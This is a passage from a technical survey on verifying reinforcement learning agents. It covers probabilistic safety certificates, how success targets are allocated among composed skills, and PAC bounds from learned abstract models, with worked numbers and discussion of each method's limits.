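- For the improved bound, the engineer also knows the largest distance that the agent can move in one step.

CLAPS avoids the limits on learning from bounded experience because it uses a known model. The verifier calculates the expected value of V from the noise distribution, so it accounts for rare events even if they never occur in training. But if the real floor is more slippery than the modeled floor, the proof does not apply to the real robot. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses part of this problem by reclaiming guarantees from existing certificates after the system has changed.

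The continuity condition excludes many manipulation tasks. When a robot hand passes close to the edge of a table, a tiny difference in position can decide whether it hits the table or moves past it, and a model with such a jump in outcome has no Lipschitz constant.

### Certifying probabilities close to one

The simple bound requires V to rise from 1 to L between the start region and the unsafe region. If the distance between them is D, the Lipschitz constant of V must be at least (L − 1)/D. For D = 0.5, certifying a probability of 99% requires a constant of at least 198, and certifying 99.9999% requires about two million. The verifier would then need an extremely fine grid.

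Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, avoid this by training the network to represent the logarithm of V. In the corridor example, V tripled with each cell, but its logarithm rises by the same amount each time. The logarithm has to climb only from 0 to log L, so with D = 0.5 the required constant is about 9 for 99% and 28 for 99.9999%. The decrease condition becomes

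log E[exp W(next state)] ≤ W(x) − ε,

where W is the logarithm of V. They also calculate tighter limits on the networks' Lipschitz constants and refine the grid only at points where a finer grid could help.

With these changes, they verified reach-avoid probabilities as high as 99.9999%. They tested only single tasks, but the composition rule would apply to sequences in the same way. If each of the three edges in the nine-room path had a 99.9999% certificate, the bound for the whole path would be 99.9997% instead of 33.0%. The method still needs a known model, a compact state space and a grid.

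*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to continuous-time systems. Its certificates cover tasks in which the agent must reach a region safely and then stay there.

### Dividing a requirement among the skills

An engineer may need to work out how good each skill must be to meet a requirement for the whole task, such as a success probability of 0.95. Neary and colleagues calculate this with a high-level model in which each state represents a group of environment states from which the same skills can start. Running skill c moves the model to the next group with probability p_c and to a failure state with probability 1 − p_c. The model is called a parametric MDP because the p_c are unknowns to solve for.

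An optimisation program chooses a plan and the skills' success targets p_c together, minimising the sum of the targets while requiring the plan to succeed with probability at least 0.95. It sets p_c to zero for skills that the plan does not use. For a plan with three skills in a row, the smallest sum gives each skill the same target, 0.95^(1/3) ≈ 0.983. If one skill cannot exceed 0.97, the other two must reach about 0.990. If it cannot exceed 0.94, no plan that needs it can meet the requirement, and the program must find a plan without it.

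The training algorithm alternates between the program and the skills:

1. Solve the program to get a target for each skill.
2. Train the skill that is furthest below its target.
3. Estimate the skill's success rate from test runs and update the model.
4. Once a skill has used up its training budget, treat its estimated success rate as the highest it can achieve.

The algorithm stops when the model predicts that the whole task meets the requirement, or when no possible plan is left.

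The 2023 experiments used a labyrinth in which some rooms contained lava and each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a different one. The shortest route used four skills and passed through the lava rooms. The skill for the first of these had a target of 0.97 but reached only 0.88 before its training budget ran out. The algorithm then switched to a route that avoided the lava, using five other skills with a target of 0.99 each, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, and met the overall requirement in fewer than two million training steps. A single policy for the whole labyrinth took about 30 million, although it was not given the start and target regions of the subtasks.

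The algorithm made the same switch when the agent saw only images of its immediate surroundings. In that test, the lava skill reached 0.94 and the model predicted an overall success probability of 0.91, which was four percentage points too low. In a continuous version, the agent rolled a ball through the labyrinth and met the requirement after 450,000 steps, while a single policy had not met it after 13 million.

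The agent also trained in turn on four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. By the fourth, it already had every skill it needed. Before the agent took a step there, the model predicted that the composed policy would meet the requirement.

These experiments do not fully meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a lower bound on each skill's success probability from every start state, but the researchers estimated an average from 300 runs with randomly chosen start states. A skill's success rate from some start states could be much lower than this average.

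The sample of 300 runs is also small for a target of 0.99. If all of them succeed, the 95% lower confidence bound on the average is 0.990, and a single failure lowers it to 0.984. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case estimates are rough, particularly in the continuous labyrinth. The predictions closely matched the measured success rates in the gridworld, which supports using the model for planning but does not certify the result.

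An engineer could combine this method with certificates. The program would set a target for each skill, and the learner and verifier would try to prove that the skill meets it. This would require a known model of the environment, which Neary and colleagues do not need.

### Planning over learned abstract models

The method in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) needs only a simulator and a map of which rooms connect. The running example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse where forklifts and workers move around. Modelling all the movements inside a room would be impractical, but drawing the map is easy.

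For each room and each exit, the agent learns a policy together with a small abstract model. The model groups the room's many states into a finite number of abstract states and predicts how the agent will move between them. The policy takes only the abstract state as input. A planner then uses the abstract models to calculate how well each policy works and chooses an exit for every room. The planner has to keep track of which door the agent entered through, because the best exit may depend on it.

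The method handles the mismatch between skills by assuming that the state in which the agent enters a room follows a distribution that depends only on the door, not on what happened in the previous room. Each policy then has a fixed value for each entrance, so the planner can multiply these values along a route. The assumption fails if, for example, one policy reaches the door at high speed and another reaches it slowly, unless the map treats these as different entrances.

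The guarantee depends on how well the abstract model predicts the environment. After each step, the researchers compare the model's distribution over the next abstract state with the true one. The transition loss is the average total variation distance between the two, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If this loss is ℓ, the policy's discounted value in the abstract model differs from its true value by at most

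γℓ/(1 − γ),

averaged over the states that the policy visits in the long run.

Because the agent does not know the true distribution, it estimates the loss by recording the probability that the model assigned to each abstract state that came next and subtracting the average from 1. After about 15,000 suitably sampled steps, the true loss is at most 0.01 higher than this estimate, with 95% confidence. This PAC guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, whereas a certificate from CLAPS is certain if its model is correct. In return, the PAC guarantee allows policies that make random choices.

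The estimate can be much too high when the environment is random. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the model predicts this perfectly. The true loss is 0, but the model gives a probability of 0.5 to whichever state comes next, so the estimated loss is 0.5.

In an earlier version of the paper, released in 2024, the estimated losses for the four exit directions in a grid world with moving adversaries were between 0.48 and 0.78. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.48 bounds the difference between two values by 48. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Bounding the difference by 0.1 would require an estimated loss of about 0.001.

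The bound for the whole route is looser still, because the states in which the agent enters rooms may be distributed differently than in training. The 2024 version multiplies the average loss by a factor that accounts for this. If both distributions cover the same states, the factor is the largest ratio between their probabilities, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of only 1.1 and 100 states, the factor is about 14,000.

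The policies worked much better than these bounds suggest. In the 2024 results, the agent reached its goal in 70% of runs with nine rooms, 11 adversaries and three lives. Using the same four exit policies, it succeeded in 57% of runs with 25 rooms, 23 adversaries and five lives. With 49 rooms and 47 adversaries, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with seven lives. The abstract model predicted values that were too high in these tests. For the nine-room task with three lives, it predicted a discounted value of 0.43, but the measured value was 0.01.

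The 2025 version adds a test in the video game Doom, where the agent sees only images. Delgrange and colleagues report that the composed policies had high success probabilities and that the abstract models' predictions were close to the observed values. A standard deep Q-learning agent had difficulty with the same tasks, even with shaped rewards. Delgrange and colleagues also warn that a run-time filter, which overrides unsafe actions, can change a policy's behaviour and so invalidate its guarantee.

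Large environments without a known model remain difficult. Delgrange (2026) writes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that methods for verifying policies during training either need strong knowledge of the environment or do not scale to large domains. He adds that estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume that the agent has already explored everywhere or that its data will not change. In his example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor discovers a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use the shortcut. He proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data there, and update the error estimates as the policy changes. The paper presents this as a research agenda and does not test it.
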